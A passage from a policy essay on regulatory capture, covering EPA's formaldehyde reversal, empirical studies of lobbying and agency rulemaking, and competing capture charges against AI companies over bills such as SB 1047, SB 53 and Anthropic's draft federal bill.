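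*EPA's proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (2025), by researchers at UCSF PRHE, found a "striking alignment" between the proposed changes and comments the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, made in May 2024. The council openly supports the proposal. The match shows that the industry got much of what it asked for, but EPA could have reached the same position by following its reviewers.

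The industry may also have influenced the science that the reviewers saw. Perkins describes documents that the Environmental Defense Fund obtained from EPA. They show that Rory Conolly, a scientist whose 2023 paper the trade association funded, spoke at a three-day meeting between EPA and industry that year. Soon afterward, a trade association employee emailed EPA to argue that 0.3 ppm was safe. EPA rejected Conolly's modeling in 2024 as too uncertain. He also presented his work to the chemicals committee. Conolly says that EPA did not properly consider his updated research, and that judging science by who paid for it is "a cop-out." But he also told Perkins that he wondered how EPA had reached its new position.

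Other evidence suggests that former lobbyists were not solely responsible for the policy reversal. Under the Biden administration, EPA had already cut the safety factor from 10 in its March 2024 draft to 3 in the final version. The trade association also did not get everything it wanted. *She Lobbied for a Carcinogen*, a New York Times article reprinted by Reader Supported News, reports that in early 2025 the association was urging EPA to discard its formaldehyde work and start again. EPA still kept its finding of unreasonable risk.

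### Applying the tests to formaldehyde

The law provides a model of the public interest by requiring EPA to use the best available science and remove unreasonable risks to health. Evidence that a particular exposure level makes people ill would show that it fails this standard.

The policy has moved toward the industry's position, but whether this is *a shift away from the public interest* depends on the science. The change may do the public little harm if the threshold theory is right and 0.3 ppm prevents irritation, but it could do real harm if low doses cause cancer or sensitive people need a larger safety margin. The California Attorney General's Office and other states call the rejection of the IRIS values arbitrary and unlawful.

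*Industry action and intent.* The lobbying is well documented, but its effect on the decision is not. Richard Briffault, a law professor quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, thinks the real issue may be the administration's political choice to appoint people who favor industry. NRDC's *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026) describes a deliberate campaign to help industry, but also says that much of it appeared in Project 2025, a plan the conservative Heritage Foundation published before the election. An open political program is less likely to count as capture. But this defense is stronger for a budget cut than for a scientific finding, because Congress told EPA to base the finding on evidence.

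Corrosive capture is plausible here but unproven. The most useful new evidence would be internal drafts showing why EPA chose a safety factor of 1 and whether its career scientists agreed. If they recommended 3 and political appointees overruled them without a scientific reason, the case for capture would be much stronger. It would be weaker if the scientists proposed the change themselves before Beck and Dekleva arrived.

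The proposal could also affect state rules. *EPA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes TSCA Rulemakings* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports that EPA planned to propose limits on formaldehyde in August 2026 and finalize them a year later. ProPublica reports that once EPA finalizes a rule based on such an assessment, states may not issue their own protections against the same chemical. A weak federal rule could keep states from adopting stronger ones.

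## What large studies of lobbying and rulemaking find

Leaded gasoline, the 737 MAX and the other cases described so far are well known because people died, sued or protested. They show how an industry can gain influence, but not how often it does, because hardly anyone writes about lobbying campaigns that failed. A study of many policies can estimate that frequency if the researchers choose the policies without regard to who won.

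Even a large study will miss some of the lobbying that keeps issues off the agenda. If a company persuades officials never to propose a safety rule, researchers have no vote to count and no draft to compare with a final text. Statistics that leave out such cases understate industry's influence. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz called this kind of influence "nondecision making" in the 1960s.

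Knowing who won is also not enough to judge the harm. Moss and Carpenter call capture pervasive or limited depending on how far industry influence distorts a policy, and weak or strong depending on whether the policy still does net good. Suppose a rule would be worth $60 million a year to the public and industry influence reduces that by $50 million. Capture is pervasive but weak, because the public still gains $10 million. If the rule would have been worth only $5 million and influence reduced that by $10 million, capture would be limited but strong, because the public would lose $5 million. None of the studies below calculated whether policies did net harm, so none can establish strong capture.

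### Ninety-eight lobbying issues

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) set out to study a random sample of the issues lobbyists work on. They drew organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the latest federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years.

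The study treated everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one "side," even if they never worked together. A side scored 2 if it got everything it wanted, 1 if it got part and 0 if it got nothing. A side that wanted no change scored 2 whenever nothing happened, whether or not its lobbying was the reason.

An organization's resources predicted very little of its success. The correlations between the two ranged from −0.04 to 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent of the issues where the researchers could compare spending, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47 percent.

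One reason is that rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side. Telephone companies and consumer groups, for example, campaigned together against a 3 percent excise tax and failed. Both are scored as having lost, so the companies' wealth cannot show up as an advantage over their allies.

Another reason is that opponents respond to each other. Suppose an industry spends $1 million on each of ten easy fights and wins nine, then spends $10 million on each of ten hard fights and wins five. If it would have won only two of the hard fights without the money, its spending produced three extra wins, but a simple correlation would hide them because the industry won less often where it spent more.

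Past lobbying has also shaped the policies now in dispute. Baumgartner and colleagues point to student loans, where banks had already secured a profitable role. The banks could lose a little in a later dispute and still be much better off than if they had never lobbied.

One side had far more resources than its opponents on only 19 of the 98 issues. The richer side defended existing policy on seven of these and won on six. It wanted change on the other twelve and got some on five, about the same rate as for all 98 issues. These are small numbers, but they suggest that money is more useful for blocking change than for bringing it about.

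Resources had larger estimated effects in a statistical model that accounted for opponents' resources than in the simple correlations. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised the estimated chance of success over two years from 76 to 94 percent for a side defending existing policy, and from 17 to 32 percent for a side seeking change. After four years, the advantage had weakened for defenders and disappeared for challengers. The president's position mattered more. If the administration wanted change, the estimated chance of keeping existing policy for two years fell from 88 to 29 percent.

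After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues. This inertia helps an industry when a hazard is new and no rule exists yet, but it also protects established safety rules from attack. The study is good evidence against the idea, sometimes implied by Stigler's 1971 article, that industries can simply buy new policies. It supports neither strong nor weak capture, because the existing policies could have served the public or resulted from earlier capture.

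The researchers acknowledge that they probably undercounted issues that only an agency handled, a gap that matters for safety regulation. They explain that the engineers and lawyers who deal with regulators often do not register as lobbyists.

### Whose preferences become policy

Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. The study used 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether the government adopted each change within four years. It then compared three possible influences: support among middle-income people, support among people at the 90th percentile of income, and the balance of major interest groups for and against.

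In a single model of policy change, affluent citizens and interest groups had substantial estimated effects, while the effect of middle-income citizens was close to zero. The government adopted about 18 percent of policy changes that one in five affluent people supported and about 45 percent of those that four in five supported. The estimated effect of business groups was nearly twice that of mass-membership groups.

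Critics mainly attacked the comparison between the affluent and the middle class:

- Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, counted the questions on which majorities of the two groups disagreed. There were only 185. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of them and the middle class on 47 percent, a gap that chance could easily produce.
- Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, pointed out that the two groups tend to rank policies in the same order. Suppose 80, 60 and 40 percent of the affluent support three policies, compared with 70, 50 and 30 percent of the middle class. A government that adopts only the most popular policy will choose the same one whichever group it follows.
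- Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulated data to argue that the method underestimates the influence of ordinary citizens when their views are so similar to those of the affluent. The original model also explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

Gilens and Page argue that if ordinary citizens get what they want only when the affluent agree, this is democracy by coincidence. That is a fair reply to Enns, but it does not answer Bashir, who doubts that the data can separate the two groups' influence.

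The choice of measure explains much of the dispute. A regression estimates how a proposal's chance of being adopted changes as support for it rises, while a count of wins records only how often the outcome matched what most of a group wanted. Since most proposals fail, a group that opposes change will win often even if it has no influence.

These criticisms leave the result for interest groups largely intact, and that result is the part most relevant to capture. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile it with the 98-issue study by arguing that a few entrenched groups influence policy while the total resources on each side cancel out. But Baumgartner and colleagues tested something close to this by counting how many of the 25 organizations that *Fortune* magazine rated most powerful were on each side. They found no relationship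 between that count and success. Organizations on the *Fortune* list opposed each other on 17 of the issues.

A likelier explanation is that the studies cover different policies. Pollsters ask about prominent proposals, but lobbyists spend much of their time on obscure ones that pollsters would rarely ask about, such as the safety factor for formaldehyde. The interest-group result is therefore consistent with weak capture of Congress on prominent issues, but it is much less informative about technical rules. It is also a correlation, so some groups may have supported proposals that politicians already wanted to adopt.

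### What agencies do with comments

Public comments on proposed rules are a better record of what each group asked an agency to do. Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) found little sign that business dominated the results, but Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) found that business had a clear advantage. Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues summarize in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), found that agencies often cite comments without acting on them.

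| Study | Rules | What counted as influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | 11, from three agencies | Changes to the proposal that commenters had requested | Little business dominance |
| Yackee and Yackee | More than 30, with almost 1,700 comments, 1994–2001 | A final rule with more or less regulation than the proposal, as commenters wanted | Business comments had influence; others did not |
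| Love | 854, 2017–2023 | A change in the binding text when the agency cites a comment | No change for about two-thirds of citations |

Golden's approach is detailed enough to show whether an agency accepted a company's minor request and rejected its main one. But eleven rules are too few for general conclusions, and the researcher has to judge which changes are important.

Yackee and Yackee also found that business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments. To compare many rules, they reduced each one to a direction, toward more regulation or less. This coding can make a small concession look the same as a large one. It can also mislead when an agency proposes a stricter rule than it expects to get. In Groll and O'Halloran's model, described earlier, an agency that wants a strictness of 10 proposes 20 and lets the industry bargain it down to 10. Coding by direction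 would count this as a victory for business, although the agency got the rule it wanted.

Love found that agencies often cite comments they end up rejecting, especially those from well-resourced groups, and argues that they do so to protect their rules in court. A citation is therefore not a reliable sign of influence. Suppose an agency cites 60 business comments and changes the text for 15 of them, and cites 40 other comments and changes the text for 18. Business comments would receive most of the citations but account for fewer than half of the changes.

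Kinnard (2026) used citations to measure how the SEC responds to comments from members of Congress. The agency responded more to high-quality comments than to comments from powerful members. The study did not measure changes in the text of the rules, so the SEC may have answered the better arguments more carefully without changing its rules in response.

Some of the changes agencies make to rules after public comment matter little. *When Will They Listen*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a comment asked only for clearer language, but significantly less often when it asked for a change in substance.

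Of these studies, Yackee and Yackee's provides the most support for weak, corrosive capture, because it found a consistent advantage for business across many ordinary rules. That support is limited because some of the changes business wanted may have improved the rules. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators in which respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which businesses can often supply. Golden's and Love's results support neither kind of capture. Tran and colleagues add that computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found at best weak associations between commenters' requests and the content of final rules.

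### Lobbying before a proposal

By the time an agency asks for comments on a proposed rule, it has usually made most of its decisions. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee 2011) examines the earlier period, when lobbyists can talk to officials off the record. Yackee surveyed 133 interested parties by telephone about what they had done on 19 rules at seven transportation agencies. All 19 began with an advance notice, in which an agency describes a problem and asks questions before it drafts a rule, so the study could include rules that the agencies later abandoned.

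Private contacts were associated with changes in the content of proposals, even after accounting for more open forms of participation. Some evidence also suggested that they helped get rules withdrawn. This is some of the most direct statistical evidence of agenda blocking, but it relies partly on participants' reports and doesn't cover ideas abandoned before the advance notice.

Interest groups can continue lobbying at the White House, where the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews important rules. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* describes a study by Haeder and Yackee that linked more lobbying there to larger changes in rules. The process tended to favor businesses, which typically sought weaker protections. The center campaigns for stronger regulation, but the finding is consistent with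 the advantage Yackee and Yackee found for business at the comment stage.

A study of votes can miss influence because it counts a legislator as a supporter even if he does nothing more than vote. One lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about a political ally who voted the way the lobbyist wanted but did not press others to do the same, because the ally wanted to raise money from high-tech companies.

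Histories of policy have the opposite bias, because historians who study major changes will seldom notice businesses that mainly prevent change. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), policy historians often credit major changes to advocacy groups rather than to the far more numerous businesses and trade associations.

### What seems to limit influence

*Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Attention from the president had no such effect. The result for Congress fits the finding that mine inspectors become stricter after accidents, which draw public attention.

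But attention does not reliably help the public. In the 98-issue study, it had almost no relationship with whether policy changed. *Policy Influence*, a study of campaigns that urge the public to write to agencies, found little evidence that these campaigns made lobbying more successful. It also found that coalitions with more members of Congress on their side were more likely to win, so congressional attention can help an industry that has more allies there.

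*Opposing industries.* Businesses were on both sides of most of the 98 issues. Near the end of the Clinton administration, the EPA cut the sulfur allowed in gasoline by 90 percent. Refiners objected to the cost, but carmakers joined environmental groups in supporting the rule. A report had shown that cleaner fuel would reduce harmful emissions more than other measures, such as redesigning engines. Carmakers had also needed unleaded gasoline in the 1970s. This check on an industry's influence is weakest when a hazard affects only workers or residents, because no other industry has a reason to fund the opposition.

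An agency that ignores a significant comment risks losing its rule in court. Levin (2025) explains that the Supreme Court now describes responding to comments as a duty under the Administrative Procedure Act. This duty makes it harder for an agency to favor an industry without explanation, but Love's results suggest that agencies often reply to comments without changing the rule.

Courts may also push lobbying into less visible stages. Yackee notes that court rulings led many departments to restrict private contacts after a rule is proposed, but not before. Judges also object when a final rule goes well beyond what the agency proposed, which gives lobbyists another reason to influence the first draft. Industries can also sue, often with more money than their opponents.

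On eleven of the 98 issues, business and labor were on opposite sides, and business won nine times. On another sixteen, business faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations. Business won nine of these and the citizen groups' side won seven. Citizen groups reported spending an average of about $178,000 on lobbying, compared with more than $1 million for corporations. There are too few cases to show that the citizen groups' involvement explains the closer results, and the groups may also have chosen issues they had a better chance of winning.

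Governments can also pay for such representation. Moss and Carpenter's strategies for preventing capture include consumer programs attached to regulators, which the law professor Daniel Schwarcz has studied. Texas, for example, has a public office that represents consumers in insurance matters. Lower premiums in states with such offices would not prove that the offices work, because those states may already have had stricter regulators. A better test would compare the same regulator's decisions in cases where the office took part with its decisions in similar cases where the office lacked the staff to do so.

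## Two opposite charges of capture in AI policy

AI companies face two opposite accusations of capture. Some critics say the leading companies promote safety rules to shut out smaller rivals, which would be entry-barrier capture. Others say the industry blocks or weakens rules that would restrain it, which would be corrosive capture. Few AI safety laws exist yet, so most of the evidence comes from bills, letters and drafts.

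On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an outline for a federal law on the most capable, or "frontier," AI models. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that two founders of its rival OpenAI called the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation." David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture."

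### Rules that rivals cannot afford

Sacks's charge depends on four premises:

- Testing, audits and paperwork cost a small company about as much as a large one.
- The leading companies can afford this and many of their competitors cannot.
- The leading companies promote the rules for that reason.
- The rules would not prevent enough harm to justify the loss of competition.

His November reply covers the first two premises. He called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If an assessment cost $2 million per model, a lab with one family of models might pay $2 million, while a company that had adapted 50 models for different customers would pay $100 million. Sacks had asserted the third premise in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on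 fearmongering," a remark the Washington Examiner quoted with approval.

People who make this charge often don't state the fourth premise, but the argument fails without it. If small developers could also cause a catastrophe, a rule that binds them may be worth having even though it raises rivals' costs.

The columnist Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, also objects to the companies' role but rejects the word "capture." He argues that big business doesn't need to capture these regulations because it is their "father." This is a fair correction if capture means taking over an existing agency. But Carpenter and Moss's definition also covers legislation, so a company that initiated a harmful law for its own benefit could still be guilty of capture. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* offers a less sinister explanation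 of the companies' role, in which lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate.

A lawsuit makes a related complaint. On September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI said publicly that they agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in federal court in California. They argue that an agreement to slow down gives customers less for their money, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some safety discussions, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the work did not need to wait for one.

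The plaintiffs allege a cartel, not capture. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A private slowdown would also help companies that did not join it. If the leaders stop for 90 days and a company 180 days behind keeps working, its gap shrinks to about 90 days. A law that slowed everyone would protect the leaders better. Amodei wants such a law because "the defection of one company" could endanger the public, but members of a cartel would also worry about defection, so his support for a law does not reveal his motive.

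### How Anthropic answers the charge

In an August 2026 post archived by The Code, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies while giving small ones an advantage. Fortune (2026) reports that he was responding to comments by the investor Gavin Baker on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts.

Anthropic made a similar point in the filing that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, warning that policies it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors" (quoted in Lansing 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). A company can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing, so this is better evidence than a blog post. But lawyers list many risks in these filings that may never materialize, and the warning does not show what Anthropic's managers expect.

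Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. Its lead gives it a reason to favor rules that preserve the current ranking, but also the most to lose from rules that hold back whoever is ahead, so its market position is consistent with either motive.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, argued in 2025 that technology firms have rarely sought protective regulation. If he is right, the charge that AI firms are seeking it needs stronger evidence than a similar charge would in an industry such as trucking, where the railroads openly asked for limits on their competitors. Facebook is a partial exception. In 2021 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed that platforms should keep their legal protection for users' posts only if they had systems for finding unlawful content. Large platforms already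 had such systems, although Zuckerberg suggested that the requirements could vary with a platform's size.

### Rules that companies stop or weaken

The opposite charge starts from public-interest theory. AI can harm people who have no contract with its developer, so competition alone will not make it safe. Legislators have proposed rules that would reduce the danger, but companies use money, access and expertise to stop or weaken them, leaving the public less protected.

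Critics' main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, writes that large parts of the technology industry fought even this narrow bill as hard as they could.

Another example is federal override of state law. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to exempt AI developers from state rules on frontier models in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

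More recent proposals would replace state laws with some federal regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies. Such a law would benefit companies if it removed state rules before the federal ones worked. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a framework OpenAI published in June 2026, which specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors needed to replace them.

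AI companies and their investors also fund election campaigns on both sides of the debate over regulation, though not in equal amounts. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It favored light national rules over separate state ones. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

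The law and policy researchers Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge made a less obvious version of the charge in 2025. As Tran and colleagues summarize it, technical arguments about whether AI is safe can lead regulators to favor voluntary standards, which suit the companies better. For example, a company might publish its own test for dangerous behavior and argue that passing it makes a legal requirement unnecessary. The test could still be scientifically sound. The company's argument would be evidence of capture only if the company had used the test to obtain a rule that protected the public less well.

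### What the companies wrote about California's bills

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage risk.

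| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July: would support it if amended. August: "its benefits likely outweigh its costs" | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it; preferred federal rules | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead |
| Meta | Opposed it; warned that it would discourage the free release of models | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it |

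Lansing's claim that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 overstates the July letter and omits the August letter, in which Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill was substantially better but that he was not certain it was worth having. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with all three, supported the bill.

Anthropic's July letter is also evidence for the second charge. The company asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to limit the government's power to act before harm occurred. The legislature adopted several of its suggestions in August. This is an unusually clear case of a company changing an AI safety bill, and Sacks accuses the same company of wanting too much regulation. The company's influence does not show that the changes were bad. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to prescribe safety practices in detail and that the threat of liability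 would encourage companies to develop better ones.

### Who is exempt from SB 53

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that adapts someone else's model is covered only if it uses that much computing itself, so the law leaves out most of the custom models Sacks worried about. Covered developers must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents.

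The heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. If the plan cost $5 million a year, that would be about 1 percent of revenue for a company just over the threshold and 0.05 percent for one with $10 billion in revenue. A start-up with $20 million in revenue does not have to write a plan.

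The law therefore burdens a mid-sized frontier company more than a very large one, but it does little to stop a small company from reaching the frontier. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it welcomed the exemption for smaller companies and noted that it and many competitors already followed the practices the bill required. The large companies could thus support the bill without changing much. This also limited any advantage Anthropic could gain over established rivals, since many of them would have few new costs.

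As computing gets cheaper, the limit of 10²⁶ operations could cover much smaller developers. The law requires a state department to review its definitions every year, starting in 2027, and recommend changes. Whether the leading companies support or resist raising the limit would be useful evidence about their motives.

Thresholds that protect small companies can also leave the public exposed. Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it ignored smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous. VandeHei and Allen report a similar concern among AI safety advocates about models that people can download and customize. If these critics are right, exempting small developers to answer Sacks's charge of capture could make a law less useful.

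### One company, different positions

OpenAI's positions have changed several times. In a 2022 paper for European Union officials, it argued that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that an American agency should license the most powerful models. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In November 2026 he and Brockman proposed that labs should have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability.

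Some of these positions are compatible, since a company can think that GPT-3 needed no special rules and that far more powerful models need a license. But OpenAI asked for strict regulation in Washington when no such bill was close to passing, and for lighter regulation in Brussels when legislators were writing a law. Critics can reasonably see this as a sign that OpenAI risked little by publicly supporting regulation. Its latest change may instead reflect rapid progress in AI, which Amodei also gave as a reason for his September appeal. Brockman's donation to Leading the Future makes the company's position harder to interpret, though an executive's donation is not company policy.

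Small companies sometimes lead the opposition to rules. In late 2023 the French start-up Mistral opposed binding duties in the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models such as its own. France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. One of Mistral's advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. The final law kept the duties and presumed that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations posed "systemic" risks. That threshold is a tenth of the later Californian one.

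This episode fits both charges. If the rules favored established companies, one would expect Mistral to resist them, as it did, but OpenAI and Google would also have benefited from weaker rules. The large companies later split over a voluntary code for complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's outline

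Anthropic's recent federal proposals let us compare more closely what a company says publicly with what it asks for in private. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, called for government power to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and also warned against overly broad powers. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Amodei's November principles, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers his position on state laws.

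| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | A foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through one of three causes | An unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who decides | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The government, through a defined administrative process |
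| Who tests models | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | Government agencies or organizations they license |
| State laws | Override of laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | States may go further in most areas |

The three causes in the draft were a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model escaping its developer's control. The word "imminent" makes the draft especially narrow. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of helping someone kill 1,000 people within the next two years. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but the government might be unable to show that an attack was about to happen.

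Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator's future income might still depend on being hired again. The arrangement resembles delegated certification at Boeing, except that the evaluators would not be the company's own staff.

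Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The draft's override provision is awkward for the company because its chief executive opposed override in 2025, though the 2025 proposal offered no federal rules in exchange. The October and November documents may differ because the company privately wanted less than it said in public and retreated after the leak. They may also differ because legislators need exact definitions, while an essay writer can use a phrase like "unacceptable risk" and leave the rest to them. The next draft Anthropic gives Congress will be better evidence than either document, because it will show whether the company keeps the November terms when it has to write them as law.

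The November outline also calls for risk assessments, outside evaluators with access similar to employees', a limit on using AI to improve itself without human involvement, and slower progress across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following the outline voluntarily. Stanton reports that the company delayed training its next model from November to January and now waits 14 days before using a new model for research on improving later ones. The delay was a real setback for Anthropic, which makes it harder to dismiss Amodei's concern as a pretense, but the company would lose less if the delay persuaded customers and legislators to trust it.

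Sacks's objection to the outline depends heavily on which models count as frontier. Under SB 53's thresholds, most small developers would be exempt from the new duties. His objection would be much stronger if every custom model had to be tested.

### What researchers have counted

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that emphasized the wrong goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These are informed opinions from a small group and cannot establish how often such influence succeeds. The interviews predate SB 53 and the companies' appeals for a slowdown.

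In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up 27 patterns of what they call corporate capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were "narrative capture," such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law," which includes breaking or disputing copyright, privacy, labor and antitrust law.

Not all of the 249 instances are capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A company can wrongly claim that regulation stifles innovation without changing any policy, and it can violate copyright without capturing the copyright office. Several articles can also report the same event. All the articles came from the periods around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, when journalists were more likely than usual to write about lobbying. The study is a useful catalog of methods,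 but it cannot show how common they are or which ones work.

Tran and colleagues' study is the largest of the three and the only one to examine what companies submitted to regulators. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates and other unsuitable files. They then counted the sources each remaining comment cited.

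Businesses supplied less evidence than most other organizations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a university comment of the same length cited between nine and ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Individuals cited even fewer sources than businesses. Tran and colleagues concluded that there is little support for the idea that the AI industry achieves information capture through comments alone.

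That conclusion fits their data, but the study doesn't test all of Wagner's theory of information capture. Wagner was concerned with the volume of material, while the study compares comments of equal length. It also excludes reports attached to comments, which might contain hundreds of pages of a company's technical material. Trade associations, which the study counts separately from businesses, cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses and more than three times as many legal sources. An AI company can therefore submit a thin comment under its own name and leave the detailed argument to its trade association.

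The study examines what commenters supplied, not whether officials followed it. Tran and colleagues note that the industry has a large advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. They criticize companies that call for "evidence-based policymaking" but supply little evidence, and suggest that the call may be a delaying tactic. The low citation counts are consistent with that, but a company may also have engineering knowledge that has not been published.

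### Applying the three tests to each charge

When companies are accused of seeking protective rules, it is reasonable to say that a rule serves the public interest if it prevents more harm than it causes through compliance costs and lost competition. A rule that causes $2 billion a year in such harm and guards against a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. Sacks accuses Anthropic of fearmongering and Amodei considers the danger serious, so they would probably disagree about whether a rule could meet that standard.

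There is little sign so far that entry-barrier capture has shifted policy away from the public interest. VandeHei and Allen note that the companies' September appeals had produced a voluntary accord at the White House but no new federal law by the start of December. California's law exempts most small developers. The companies have acted, through drafts, donations and essays, but nobody has produced a document in which a leading AI company says it wants a safety rule in order to hurt competitors. Entry-barrier capture is therefore unproven, and for now the charge is mostly a warning about laws Congress might pass.

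The charge that companies weaken rules has more support. If the public interest is what elected majorities repeatedly choose, the California legislature's vote for SB 1047 is some evidence of it, though a single vote does not show a repeated choice. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor whom Stanton quotes, says that voters in the 2026 midterms showed they were "unhappy about AI," but legislators can't infer from that which safety duties voters want. Companies lobbied openly against SB 1047, and SB 53 later dropped its audits and shutdown requirement.

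The industry's effect on the outcome is less clear. Newsom, also an elected official, gave his own reasons for the veto. He then asked academic experts for advice, and their 2025 report recommended many of the disclosure rules that went into SB 53. The industry also lost when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state laws. Trump's later order against those laws is weaker evidence of capture because it was part of an open political program.

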